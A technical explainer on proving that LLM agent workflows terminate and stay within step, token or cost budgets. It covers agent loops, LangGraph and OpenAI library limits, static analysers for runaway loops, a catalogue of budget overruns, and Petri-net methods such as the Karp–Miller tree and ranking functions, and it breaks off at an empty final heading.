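# Proving that LLM agent workflows stop and stay within budget

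## What a termination or resource proof claims about an agent workflow

An LLM agent workflow is a program in which large language models, software tools and people pass work to one another, often in loops. A termination proof establishes, before the program starts, that every possible run will end. A resource proof establishes an upper limit on the steps, tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) or dollars that any run can use. Both kinds of proof come from program verification, a field decades older than language models. Its methods start from the text of a program, but the text of a workflow does not determine what a language model inside it will answer, so a proof about the workflow has to hold whatever the model answers.

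### Agents, handoffs and step limits

An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this loop in the company's own agent software. The model receives a prompt and replies with text, a tool call (a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or run a command), or both. The software carries out the tool call and returns the result to the model. Each such round trip is a turn, and the loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. In Anthropic's example, fixing a set of failing tests takes four turns, but the program does not set that number. A developer can set a maximum number of turns and a maximum spend, both of which default to "No limit".

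OpenAI's agent library runs nearly the same loop, but the language model can also make a handoff, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. The library then switches to another agent and continues the loop with that one. If the run exceeds its permitted number of turns, the library raises an error.

Developers who combine several agents often define the permitted routes in a workflow graph. In LangGraph, a widely used library from LangChain, the graph consists of nodes, which are functions that do the work, and edges, which determine what runs next. LangChain's *Graph API overview* distinguishes normal edges, which always lead to the same node, from conditional edges, where a routing function uses the current state to choose the next node or end the run. The graph runs in super-steps, and nodes that run in parallel share a super-step. LangGraph also imposes a step limit from outside the graph,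 called the recursion limit. In the JavaScript edition, it allows 25 super-steps per run by default and then stops the run with an error.

In one three-agent workflow, a research agent collects material and passes it to an analysis agent, which writes a report. A verifying agent either accepts the report, which ends the run, or sends it back to the analysis agent for another attempt. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a faulty version of this pipeline that has no accepting exit, so every verdict leads back to the analysis agent. LangGraph compiles the faulty graph without reporting an error. LangChain's help page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* shows the same mistake with two nodes that point at each other. Under a recursion limit of 25 steps, the three-agent workflow can run its research step and twelve rounds of analysis and verification.

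### Termination, boundedness, resource bounds and proper completion

Termination means that every possible execution ends after finitely many steps. The correct version of the example, which has the accepting exit, still doesn't meet this definition because the verifying agent might reject every draft. That endless execution remains possible even if the agent accepts nine drafts in ten.

That same workflow is bounded. A bounded system can run forever, but its number of pending items (messages, tasks, running agents) never exceeds some fixed number. Here that number is one, because a single draft travels between the agents.

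If a counter permits three send-backs, the research agent runs once and the analysis and verifying agents run at most four times each, for a total of at most nine steps. With *k* permitted send-backs, the maximum is 1 + 2(*k* + 1) steps. This is a resource bound because anyone can calculate it from the program before the run.

A workflow can also terminate on every run without having a bound on the number of steps. Suppose the research agent writes a list of questions and the workflow starts one analysis for each, with no verification. LangGraph's Send construct supports this pattern, where the number of items is known only at run time. Every list is finite, so every run ends. But if the program sets no maximum list length, there is no fixed limit on the number of steps or pending analyses across all runs. Capping the list at twenty questions restores the bound. Termination without a bound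 requires a step with infinitely many possible outcomes, because Kőnig's lemma guarantees that a longest execution exists if each step has finitely many outcomes and every execution from the starting state ends.

Proper completion means that a run reaches its intended exit and leaves no work pending. A run that stops with an error after the fourth rejection has terminated, but it has not produced a report. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a formal calculus for composing agents, comes with a checker that makes this distinction. The checker warns of "forced truncation" if an agent's configuration has an iteration cap but no exit of its own.

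Workflow soundness is a related property from the study of business processes. A workflow is sound if every case can finish properly from any point it reaches, and every step can run in some case. Soundness and termination do not imply each other. The example with unlimited send-backs is sound because the verifying agent can still accept after any number of them, but it may never stop.

| Version of the example | Does every run end? | Most items pending | Most steps | Can every run still finish properly? |
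|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited send-backs | No | 1 | No limit | Yes |
| Three send-backs, then an error | Yes | 1 | 9 | No |
| Three send-backs, then delivery marked "unverified" | Yes | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| One analysis per question, any number of questions | Yes | No limit | No limit | Yes |

None of these properties concerns the quality of the report, so a workflow can complete properly and still deliver nonsense. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that in the dominant agent frameworks, a step ends when the agent declares it finished in its own output.

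### Letting the language model answer anything

The proof assumes nothing about how the language model will behave and treats each reply as an arbitrary choice among the answers the program allows. The verifying agent, for example, may either accept or send back the work each time it is called. The proof must also account for replies that do neither. OpenAI's library, for instance, raises an error when a language model produces malformed output, and the proof treats that error as another way for a run to end.

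The result is an over-approximation, a mathematical model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Every real execution is also an execution of the model, so if no execution in the model has more than nine steps, no real execution does either. Chen and colleagues build their analyser this way. Where a router picks the next step at run time, the analyser collects every target the router could pick and treats the choice as non-deterministic.

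A proof that an agent loop halts can be short and need not assume anything about what the language model writes. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a loop in which a critic reviews successive drafts and several signals can stop the process early. It proves that the loop halts within *T*max rounds for any sequence of drafts, including an adversarial one. The critic adds one to a counter in every round, the stopping rule fires whenever the counter reaches *T*max, and no signal or setting can disable that condition. The paper also proposes that successive drafts change less and less in meaning, but treats this only as a conjecture to measure because it depends on what the model writes.

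Because the model over-approximates the system, anything that never happens in the model never happens in the system, but something that can happen in the model may be impossible in the system. For example, the verifying agent in the model can always accept, but a real language model with a badly written prompt might reject everything, so the "yes" entries in the last column of the table hold only for the model. Similarly, an endless execution in the model may be impossible in the real system, so a failed termination proof is a warning about a system that may never hang in practice.

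*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. In its leading example, from the open-source project bisheng, the code calls a language model and, when the reply requests a web search, appends that reply and the request's arguments to the message history. It then calls the model again with the longer history. The loop ends only when a reply contains no tool calls, which may never happen if the model can return any reply. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 repositories with a static analyser, which reads code without running it, and confirmed 68 of its 74 findings by hand, in 47 projects. They attribute such failures partly to limits that developers left out or set to ineffective values, and partly to limits placed outside the loop they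 should cover.

### Calls that return and effects inside the model

A proof that is independent of the language model still rests on assumptions, and the first is that every call returns. A bound of nine steps doesn't make a workflow stop if the fourth step waits forever for a database to respond. A timeout fixes this by treating a missing response as an outcome, and OpenAI's library lets developers set one on a tool. People can cause the same problem, since an approval request can go unanswered for months. Chen and colleagues' analyser counts a human checkpoint as an end point because execution may pause there.

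The model must also include every effect that bears on the bound. The nine-step figure assumes that nothing resets the send-back counter, but deployed software can reset such counters. If a message is still waiting when a turn reaches its limit, Anthropic's agent software opens a new turn for that message and restarts the count. Chen and colleagues found a project that reset its count of sub-agent failures each time the code rewrapped the agent, so the program could never reach its cap. The maintainers have since fixed it. LangGraph reruns an interrupted or retried node from the start, including any side effects that came before the interruption. If a tool called by the analysis agent can start a new run of the whole workflow, a bound of nine steps per run does not limit the number of runs.

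A single step in the model can also involve a lot of work. A LangGraph node, for example, may contain a complete agent loop with its own turns and tool calls. A limit of 25 super-steps then restricts how often such loops start, but an uncapped loop can still use unlimited resources.

### What the halting problem rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if the program halts, and halts if it doesn't. When given its own text, D would halt if and only if it doesn't halt. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

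No procedure can decide for every workflow whether it terminates, because workflow nodes are ordinary functions. Given any program P, a developer can write a graph with one node that executes a single instruction of P and a conditional edge that returns to the node until P has halted. That workflow terminates exactly when P halts, so a procedure that decided termination for every workflow would also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. Testing doesn't avoid this limit, because a test observes finitely many steps, and over those steps an endless run looks the same as a long one.

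Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Verification researchers have built many tools that sometimes answer "don't know" instead. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) compares language models with the best of these tools. Termination is much easier to prove when a workflow has explicit counters. Bhardwaj and colleagues use induction on the attempt counter to prove that a single loop ends. They then allow repair, in which a later failure re-runs a finished step and restores its spent attempts. No general procedure is available for workflows with repair, so they give sufficient conditions for termination.

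The other option is to restrict the class of models, which over-approximation often does automatically. Once arbitrary choice replaces the language models, the example with three send-backs has only eleven states: research, analysis with zero to three send-backs used, verification with zero to three, and two endings. A program can list all the states and search for a cycle, and it will find none because each trip around the loop raises the send-back count. The version with unlimited send-backs has fewer states but contains a cycle, so the same search shows that its model can run forever. Petri nets, which can represent any number of pending items, are more expressive than these finite models but less expressive than arbitrary programs. Termination and boundedness are still decidable for ordinary Petri nets.

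### Documented overruns

The catalogue in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) is the most systematic record of what happens without such bounds. It lists 63 confirmed incidents in which LLM agents overran a budget. Khan started with agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, and kept the 21 that offered a budget setting or had an issue with a title about runaway cost. Khan then searched their issue trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and retained 110 of the 167 candidates found. These 110 comprise the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases. In the most expensive incident, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150.

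A second person, who had not seen the original labels, coded the material again. Khan measures the agreement between the two coders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.837, which is high, on a scheme of four classes (bug fixed, bug unfixed, maintainer's statement, feature request). The figure of 63 comes from a different set of four groups, which Khan describes as a coarser editorial grouping. No single column of the published data reproduces that grouping, although a summary table in the paper attaches the 0.837 to it. The exact count of 63 is therefore less well supported than the labels.

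Khan's evidence establishes that budget overruns recur across independently developed projects, but the catalogue does not show how common they are, and Khan does not claim that it does. Khan selected projects with signs of budget trouble and then looked for reports of it, so the search was bound to find some. The catalogue also leaves out closed-source products and anything that companies recorded only internally. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without the budget filter and found qualifying reports in 12, but only one person did that coding.

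Khan also sorted the 110 entries by mechanism, but the two raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.44), so the counts are rough. Retry loops form the largest group, with 27 entries, and 11 more concern agents that delegate to many others at once. A bound on steps addresses both. Many of the rest involve how much a single step uses. In 13 entries, prompts grow as the run goes on, and in one case a single model call consumed up to two million tokens. Khan's own remedy, a Rust library, therefore tracks money spent and blocks any call whose estimated cost would exceed the cap.

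## Getting a checkable model out of the workflow's code

To prove that a workflow takes at most nine steps, someone must first turn its code into a model. Doing this by hand is slow. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) needed about 60 lines in the language of SPIN, an established model checker, to describe an email workflow with eight nodes. Researchers have therefore built extractors, which read the code and produce a graph of the steps, the possible moves between them and the counters that limit repetition. If the extractor misses a move, the graph may lack a loop that the workflow contains, and a bound that holds for the graph may be false for the workflow.

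### From source text to a graph

An extractor starts by parsing the source files and working out what each name refers to. In `tools=[send_email]`, for example, `send_email` may refer to an object created in another file. If the extractor doesn't resolve that name, the graph has no edge from the agent to its tool. Hou and colleagues' analyser, IAL-Scan, follows import aliases, local assignments, object fields and the return values of functions that construct agents, but it does not track every object through the whole program.

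The extractor then translates framework calls into nodes and edges. In LangGraph, `add_node` creates a node and `add_edge` creates an edge, but an ordinary code analyser treats both only as function calls with text arguments. Chen and colleagues ran CodeQL, GitHub's general-purpose analyser, on 135 buggy workflows, and it found about 7% of the bugs.

OpenAI's library is harder to read because the program never lists the edges. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand over to a second agent, which can send email. The program names the second agent only in a list of permitted handoffs and never calls it, so an extractor needs a rule that treats each entry in the list as an edge. The paper's extractor, also called AgentFlow, recognises 143 constructs of this kind across five frameworks, 48 of them in OpenAI's library.

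Tools and errors add more edges. An agent needs an edge to each of its tools and an edge back, because the framework returns every tool result to the language model. If a tool is an agent, as OpenAI's library permits, the edge leads into another loop. Exception handlers can also create loops. In the open-source project LiteRAG, the code asks a language model for a plan. If parsing the answer fails, the exception handler suppresses the error, and the code repeats the request until it gets an answer it can parse.

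Extractors differ widely in how much of this they recover. Wang and colleagues ran three of them on the same 60 projects. The median per project was 17 nodes and 28 edges for AgentFlow, four nodes and no edges for Agent-Wiz, and 2.5 nodes and two edges for Agentic Radar, which failed on 29 projects. These counts don't measure correctness, and AgentFlow's edges include data flows that the other tools ignore. Even so, a graph without edges can't show any loops the program contains.

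APSIS, the analyser by Chen and colleagues, avoids some of the guesswork by loading the workflow object that the framework has already built. If the program reads its node names from a file, for example, the finished object contains those nodes. But the object reflects only one configuration, and it does not show loops inside the functions that the nodes run.

### Which counters limit which loops

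The last step of extraction is to find the counters and determine which loops they limit. A counter forces a loop to end only if every iteration increases it and checks it against a fixed limit, and nothing resets it while the loop runs. In LangGraph, a developer can keep the counter in the shared state. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, any node can write to any part of that state, and by default a new value replaces the old one. Any node could therefore reset the counter to zero, so the extractor must examine every node that can run while the loop is active.

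A counter can also limit the wrong loop. If an evaluator repeatedly sends work back to an agent capped at ten turns, the cap limits the length of each visit but not the number of visits. IAL-Scan therefore counts a cap as a limit only on the loop it constrains. Other counters have no effect. Chen and colleagues found a loop in the open-source project DATAGEN whose step limit the program could never reach.

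LangGraph's recursion limit bounds every loop in the graph but not loops inside a node. In Python, the default has been 10,007 super-steps since version 1.1.4, compared with 25 in JavaScript. An environment variable can change the default, so a bound that relies on the default holds only for a particular version and configuration.

### Loops without an exit, with a model-controlled exit and with a counter

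An analyser finds loops by computing strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. It then has to work out how a run can leave each group.

A loop without an exit has no edge leading out. In the faulty research pipeline, the verifying agent always returns the draft to the analysis agent, so the run never ends, whatever the language models answer. A loop with a model-controlled exit has an edge leading out, but the run takes it only if the language model gives a particular answer, such as accepting the draft. A loop with a counter ends after a fixed number of trips even if the model never gives that answer.

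The standard check for exits catches only loops that have no exit. Agentproof searches forward from the start to find every node that a run can reach, then backward from the exits to find every node that can lead to one. A node found only by the forward search is trapped. Xavier and colleagues prove that if the check finds no trapped node, every reachable node has a path to an exit. But a run does not have to take that path. They also define an execution trace as a finite sequence, so their proofs do not cover endless runs.

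| Research pipeline | Can every step reach an exit? | Does every run end? |
|---|---|---|
| The verifying agent always sends the draft back | No | No |
| The verifying agent accepts or sends back, without limit | Yes | No |
| The verifying agent accepts or sends back, at most three times | Yes | Yes |

Hou and colleagues assigned one or more root causes to each of their 68 confirmed failures. They attributed 23 to a loop without an exit, 26 to termination controlled by the language model, and 28 to retries controlled by a tool's result. Based on these labels, a check for missing exits could have found a problem in about a third of the cases.

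### The Moonshot web-search loop

The bisheng case shows how an analyser can recognise a model-controlled exit. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi language models, offers web search as a built-in tool. The language model writes the search arguments, the calling program sends them back unchanged, and Moonshot then runs the search. In bisheng, this exchange takes place inside a function that wraps the language model, which in simplified form looks like this:

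```python
reason = None
while reason in (None, "tool_calls"):
    reply = call_model(history)
    reason = reply.finish_reason
    for request in reply.tool_calls:
        if request.name == "$web_search":
            history += [reply, request.arguments]
        else:
            break
return reply
```

IAL-Scan records the `while` loop, the condition that keeps it running, the model call (which costs money) and the growing history. It then adds edges from the loop to the model call, from the call to the longer history, and from the history back to the start of the loop. These edges form a strongly connected component.

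The loop ends when `reason` is anything other than `None` or `tool_calls`, so the component has an exit and would pass an exit check. But IAL-Scan traces `reason` back to the language model's reply, so it keeps the exit in the graph without counting it as a bound. It also has to detect that the `break` statement leaves only the inner `for` loop. The function has no limit on calls and no timeout, so IAL-Scan reports it.

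Kimi's published sample code also loops until the language model stops requesting tools, and has no cap. In the sequence described in the documentation, the program returns the search arguments, Moonshot runs the search, and the model produces a final answer, which would end the loop after two model calls. But according to a separate Kimi guide, its examples use a loop because the model typically makes more than one tool call, especially when searching online.

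Each search can also use many tokens; the results of one search in Kimi's sample run took up 13,046. Each pass through the loop lengthens the history, so Moonshot would eventually reject the request as too long, and the resulting error might end the loop. But that limit is specific to Moonshot's service, and other code could keep looping by catching the error or shortening the history.

A counter in bisheng's own code would be more reliable. If the loop could run at most five times, the function would make at most five model calls, whatever the replies contained. The developer would still have to decide what the function should return if the fifth reply contained another search request.

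### What the analysers found and missed

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five contained structural defects, and Agentproof found all of them. In one, a brainstorming workflow, the agents took turns forever because no path led to the exit. Agentproof checked artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes in about 105 milliseconds.

This test is weak evidence of how many defects Agentproof would miss in other people's code. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the workflows to include known mistakes and tested the extractors on only 27 small examples that imitate the frameworks. Agentproof also cannot detect changes that a program makes to its graph during a run, and its exit checks pass every loop whose exit the model controls.

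To build APSIS, Chen and colleagues collected 861 bug reports from developers about 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as faults in how a workflow fits together. In about three quarters of these faults, the nodes and edges look correct, and the problem is in what a step or a piece of shared state does. For example, two parallel steps may write to the same slot, so one result overwrites the other. APSIS adds such details to the graph as labels, and its twelve detectors are logical rules that match combinations of nodes, edges and labels.

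The test used 135 reported bugs, each with a buggy workflow and a fix the maintainers had accepted. APSIS found all but 22 of the bugs (84%), and 91% of its warnings were correct. It found 81% of the bugs in the category that includes runaway loops, compared with 24% when it used only rules about the shape of the graph.

This does measure how often APSIS misses bugs, but only bugs that are visible in the workflow's graph, because Chen and colleagues excluded the rest. The test cases also come from the same collection as the 31 reports that guided the detectors' design, so APSIS may miss a larger share of unfamiliar bugs.

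When run on more than 40 open-source projects outside the collection, APSIS found 36 new bugs. Maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One of the 36 is a loop in CopilotKit that ends only when a language model sets a flag, so APSIS can catch at least some loops whose exit the model controls. However, its published rule for runaway loops looks for a cycle without a valid exit, and in some frameworks an edge out of the cycle counts as one. APSIS does not calculate how many times a loop can repeat.

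IAL-Scan is the only one of the three designed specifically to find loops that lack an effective bound. Its static analysis of 6,549 Python repositories produced 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. A language model then discarded the candidates it judged harmless, leaving 74 findings. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of these. The other six were false alarms, in which the loop had a real limit that was hard to recognise, such as a library default of three iterations.

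The language-model filter's results vary between runs and between models. When Hou and colleagues ran the analysis three times on the same projects, the static stage produced the same 340 candidates each time, but 68, 64 and then 60 confirmed failures survived the filter. With three other language models as the filter, between 41 and 54 survived.

Hou and colleagues also looked for failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They ran a coding agent on the 264 projects and separately used a language model to examine individual files. Together, the two methods flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, and manual review confirmed seven as real failures. The true number could be higher, because the coding agent hit a time or error limit in 75 projects and the file-by-file examination covered only 37% of the files. Neither method was run on the remaining 6,285 repositories, so the number of failures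 IAL-Scan missed there is unknown.

### Why an empty report proves nothing

IAL-Scan reported nothing for more than 6,400 repositories. Those workflows may be free of unbounded loops, but the extractor may have missed an edge, or the filter may have discarded a real failure. When IAL-Scan cannot determine where a call leads, it records the uncertainty and draws no edge. This is reasonable for a bug finder, since guessed edges cause false alarms, but a loop can go undetected if the missing edge is part of it.

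Wang and colleagues measured a similar problem in AgentFlow, which they used to find places where prompt text could influence a dangerous tool call. They examined 100 agents that had access to such tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found nine real risks. AgentFlow's misses had causes that included tools the program attached during the run and custom code for coordinating agents, both of which would also hide loops.

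For a proof to hold for the real workflow, the extractor must include every move the program might make and ignore any counter it cannot verify. Then, if every loop in the extracted graph has a valid counter, every loop in the real workflow has one too. These rules produce more false alarms, and for some workflows the graph will not support any bound.

A check that an exit exists should use only edges that the program can definitely take, while a termination proof must include every edge that it might take. Suppose a developer gives the verifying agent a routing function that always returns to the analysis agent, but the extractor cannot read that function. If the extractor adds every possible edge, one of them leads to the exit, and a loop without an exit appears to have one.

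### Dynamic routing, subgraphs and run-time fan-out

A sound extractor has to include every node that a router might choose. In LangGraph, the developer can supply a map from the router's return values to the permitted nodes. Chen and colleagues found a case in LangChain's own code where the router returned a value that was missing from the map, and the run crashed. The extractor can therefore rely on the map, because any other value ends the run with an error. If the developer supplies neither a map nor type hints, LangGraph's diagram shows edges to every node, according to LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*. A termination proof should then also assume that the router can choose any node.

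LangGraph's Command construct lets a node or a tool choose the next node directly. The developer can list the possible destinations in a type annotation, which LangGraph uses to draw the graph. Python does not enforce annotations, so the extractor must check the function's code or treat every node as a possible destination. Any fixed edges from the node also remain active, so the run may follow both those edges and the route chosen through Command at once.

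Imported subgraphs may contain loops. APSIS combines a parent workflow with its sub-workflow if both are available when the program builds them. However, LangChain's *Use subgraphs* explains that LangGraph can discover a subgraph in advance only if the developer adds it as a node or calls it inside a node, not if a tool function calls it. When an extractor cannot inspect a subgraph, it must treat the call as unbounded unless the subgraph comes with a proved limit on its steps.

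Even a bound on the subgraph may not be enough. In LangGraph, a node inside a subgraph can send the run directly to a node in the parent graph. This can create a loop that neither graph contains on its own, so the extractor has to join the two before it looks for loops.

Run-time fan-out, such as starting one analysis per question with LangGraph's Send construct, adds the problem of counting copies. APSIS identifies the nodes these copies can run, but an edge in its graph looks the same whether it stands for one copy or a thousand. To prove a bound, the extractor must find a limit in the code, such as an instruction that keeps only the first twenty questions. A prompt that asks for at most twenty questions is not enough, because the language model can return more. Without a limit in the code, the extracted model must allow any number of copies, and an ordinary graph of nodes and edges cannot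 record how many are still waiting.

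## Deciding boundedness and termination with a Petri net

A Petri net records how many drafts or sub-tasks are waiting as well as where a run can go next. *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (Esparza and Nielsen, 2024), a survey of results up to the 1990s, credits the model to Carl Adam Petri's 1962 doctoral dissertation. For a net with a fixed starting point, a search procedure always determines whether the net is bounded and whether it terminates, though it can take a very long time. Linear inequalities often answer the same questions quickly, and they also give a maximum number of steps.

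### Places, transitions and firing

A Petri net consists of places, transitions, and arcs between them. Each place holds a whole number of tokens, which here represent pending items, not the word fragments that providers bill for. A marking *M* gives the number of tokens in each place.

Montali, in *Formal Analysis of Process Control-Flow with Petri-Nets*, defines the rules for arcs with weights. Write *W*(*p*, *t*) for the number of tokens that transition *t* takes from place *p*, and *W*(*t*, *p*) for the number it puts there. The transition is enabled if every place *p* holds at least *W*(*p*, *t*) tokens. An enabled transition can fire, and the new marking is then

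*M*′(*p*) = *M*(*p*) − *W*(*p*, *t*) + *W*(*t*, *p*) for every place *p*.

If several transitions are enabled, any one of them may fire next. This free choice lets a net represent a language model that might give any answer.

The research pipeline needs four places. A token in `start` means that research has not begun. A token in `a` is work waiting for the analysis agent, a token in `v` is a draft waiting for the verifying agent, and a token in `done` is a finished report. There are four transitions, all with arcs of weight one:

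- *research* turns a token in `start` into a token in `a`;
- *analyse* turns a token in `a` into a token in `v`;
- *send-back* turns a token in `v` into a token in `a`;
- *accept* turns a token in `v` into a token in `done`.

The start marking *M*₀ has one token in `start` and none elsewhere, written (1, 0, 0, 0). The verifying agent's two verdicts are transitions that consume the same token, so firing one disables the other.

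The incidence matrix *C* lists the net effect of each transition on each place, so its entry for *p* and *t* is *W*(*t*, *p*) − *W*(*p*, *t*):

| | research | analyse | send-back | accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `start` | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `a` | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| `v` | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| `done` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a run from *M*₀ fires each transition *t* exactly *x*(*t*) times, it ends at the marking *M* = *M*₀ + *Cx*. Esparza (2019), in *Petri Nets*, calls this the marking equation and proves it by induction on the length of the run. The order of the firings does not affect the final marking, but it does affect whether the run is possible. For example, one *analyse* and one *send-back* satisfy the equation from the start marking, but neither can fire there because `a` and `v` are empty.

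The net reproduces the earlier finding that this workflow is bounded but can run forever. The net has four reachable markings, each with a single token in one of the four places. After *research*, the transitions *analyse* and *send-back* can alternate without end.

### The Karp–Miller tree

Extra tokens never disable a transition. So if a sequence of firings leads from a marking *M* to a marking *M*′ that has at least as many tokens in every place, the sequence can be repeated indefinitely from *M*′. If *M*′ also has more tokens than *M* in some place, each repetition adds tokens there, and the net is unbounded. Esparza also proves the converse, that every unbounded net has a reachable marking from which such a sequence starts.

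Richard Karp and Raymond Miller turned this fact into an algorithm in 1967. It uses the symbol ω for "arbitrarily many". ω is larger than every number, and adding a number to ω or subtracting one from it gives ω.

1. Make the start marking the root of a tree.
2. Choose a node that is still unprocessed, with marking *M*. If one of its ancestors has the same marking, close the node and choose another.
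3. For each transition enabled at *M*, compute the marking *M*′ that results from firing it.
4. Compare *M*′ with every marking on the path from the root to *M*. If one of them is different from *M*′ and nowhere larger, write ω in each place where *M*′ is larger.
5. Add *M*′ to the tree as a child of *M*. Repeat from step 2 until no unprocessed node is left.

The net is bounded if and only if no ω appears in the finished tree.

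The algorithm always finishes. Suppose it built an infinite tree. Each node has at most one child per transition, so by Kőnig's lemma the tree would have an infinite branch. An ω never disappears further down a branch, so from some node onwards the same places would hold ω. By Dickson's lemma, any infinite sequence of vectors of natural numbers contains a vector that is no larger in any component than some later one. Applied to the remaining places from that node onwards, the lemma gives two nodes whose markings are either equal or larger at the later node. If they are equal, step 2 would have closed the branch. If the later one is larger, step 4 would have written another ω. Both cases are contradictions, because the branch is infinite and no further place gains an ω.

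Now suppose the verifying agent answers each rejection with two separate revision tasks. *Send-back* then takes one token from `v` and puts two in `a`. The tree for this variant has seven nodes, apart from children that only repeat an ancestor:

| Node | Reached by | Marking (`start`, `a`, `v`, `done`) | After comparison with ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | (1, 0, 0, 0) | unchanged |
| 2 | *research* from 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | unchanged |
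| 3 | *analyse* from 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | unchanged |
| 4 | *accept* from 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | unchanged, nothing can fire |
| 5 | *send-back* from 3 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, ω, 0, 0), because of node 2 |
| 6 | *analyse* from 5 | (0, ω, 1, 0) | (0, ω, ω, 0), because of node 5 |
| 7 | *accept* from 6 | (0, ω, ω, 1) | (0, ω, ω, ω), because of node 6 |

The ω at node 5 already proves that pending work can grow without limit. Each round of *analyse* and *send-back* adds one token to `a`, so after the research and ten such rounds, eleven tasks are waiting. The later nodes show that unverified drafts and finished reports can also pile up.

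The same tree decides termination, as *ω-Petri nets* (2013) notes. A net can run for ever exactly when some run reaches a marking and, after at least one more firing, another with at least as many tokens in every place. In the tree, this appears either as an ω or as a node that repeats an ancestor. The original pipeline's tree contains no ω, but *send-back* leads to (0, 1, 0, 0), repeating the marking two levels above, so the net can run for ever.

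Writing ω discards the exact count. If *send-back* put three tokens in `a` instead of two, the finished tree would be the same, but the net would behave differently. With two tokens, a run can finish with exactly two reports in `done` and nothing pending. With three, that outcome is impossible because each *send-back* raises the total by two, so the total is always odd. The Karp–Miller tree therefore does not solve the reachability problem, which is to decide whether a net can reach one exact marking.

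Arc weights in a plain net are fixed, so no single transition can start one analysis for each question on a list of unknown length. A modeller can use a transition that adds one question at a time, but that transition could fire forever, so the net fails to terminate even though every real list is finite. *ω-Petri nets* adds arcs that move any number of tokens in one firing, and adapts the tree to them.

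### Linear tests for boundedness and termination

The linear tests use only the incidence matrix, so they don't explore markings one by one as building the tree does. If every place *p* has a weight *y*(*p*), the total weight of a marking *M* is *y*·*M*, the sum of *y*(*p*)*M*(*p*) over all places. When a transition fires, the total changes by that transition's entry in the row vector *y*ᵀ*C*.

**Boundedness.** If every weight is positive and *y*ᵀ*C* ≤ 0, the net is bounded from every start marking.

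*Proof.* Let *M* be reachable from *M*₀ by a run with firing counts *x* ≥ 0. The marking equation gives *y*·*M* = *y*·*M*₀ + *y*ᵀ*Cx* ≤ *y*·*M*₀. No place contributes a negative amount to *y*·*M*, so *y*(*p*)*M*(*p*) ≤ *y*·*M*₀, and place *p* never holds more than *y*·*M*₀ / *y*(*p*) tokens. ∎

For the original pipeline, giving every place a weight of 1 is enough. Each column of *C* sums to exactly zero, so the total weight stays at 1 and no place ever holds more than one token. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models reason about such nets, applies the same condition in reverse by picking positive weights first and then building only transitions that do not raise the weighted total. Every net it generates this way is therefore bounded.

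The variant with two revision tasks has no suitable weights. *Analyse* requires *y*(`v`) ≤ *y*(`a`), and *send-back* requires 2*y*(`a`) ≤ *y*(`v`), so 2*y*(`a`) ≤ *y*(`a`), which no positive number satisfies. *Checking marking reachability with the state equation in Petri net subclasses* (2020) states the general rule. A net is unbounded from some start exactly when there are firing counts *x* ≥ 0 for which *Cx* has no negative entry and at least one positive one. Here, firing *analyse* and *send-back* once each meets this condition, with a net gain of one token in `a`. A linear-programming solver therefore returns either weights that prove boundedness or firings to look for in the code.

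Those firings may be impossible from the actual start marking. Suppose the workflow has a debug mode in which a transition takes a token from a place `debug`, returns it, and adds an entry to a log. If the mode is off, `debug` is empty and the transition never fires, so the log stays empty. The net still fails the test, because taking and returning the token cancel out in *C*, leaving only the added log entry. Esparza uses a net like this to show that linear tests can fail to recognize bounded nets. The Karp–Miller tree correctly shows that the net is bounded.

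If every weight in *y* is at least zero and every entry of *y*ᵀ*C* is at most −1, the net terminates from every start marking *M*₀ after at most *y*·*M*₀ firings.

*Proof.* Each firing lowers the total weight by at least 1, so after *n* firings the total is at most *y*·*M*₀ − *n*. No weight or token count is negative, so the total cannot be negative either. Hence *n* ≤ *y*·*M*₀. ∎

The total weight is a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Unlike the boundedness test, the termination test allows places of weight zero, since it only has to count firings. Zuleger (2017), in *Ranking Functions for Vector Addition Systems*, notes that ranking functions can serve as certificates of termination. A reviewer can check the weights with a little arithmetic, without trusting the program that found them.

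The original pipeline fails the test. *Analyse* requires *y*(`v`) − *y*(`a`) ≤ −1, and *send-back* requires *y*(`a`) − *y*(`v`) ≤ −1. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2, so they can't both hold.

A plain net fails the termination test when no suitable weights exist. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, there are then firing counts *x* ≥ 0, not all zero, for which *Cx* has no negative entry. The net can repeat those firings forever from a start marking with enough tokens in every place. The test therefore decides exactly whether a plain net terminates from every start. It can still fail for a net that terminates from the one start the developer cares about, for the same reason as in the debug example.

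### Adding fuel to the loop

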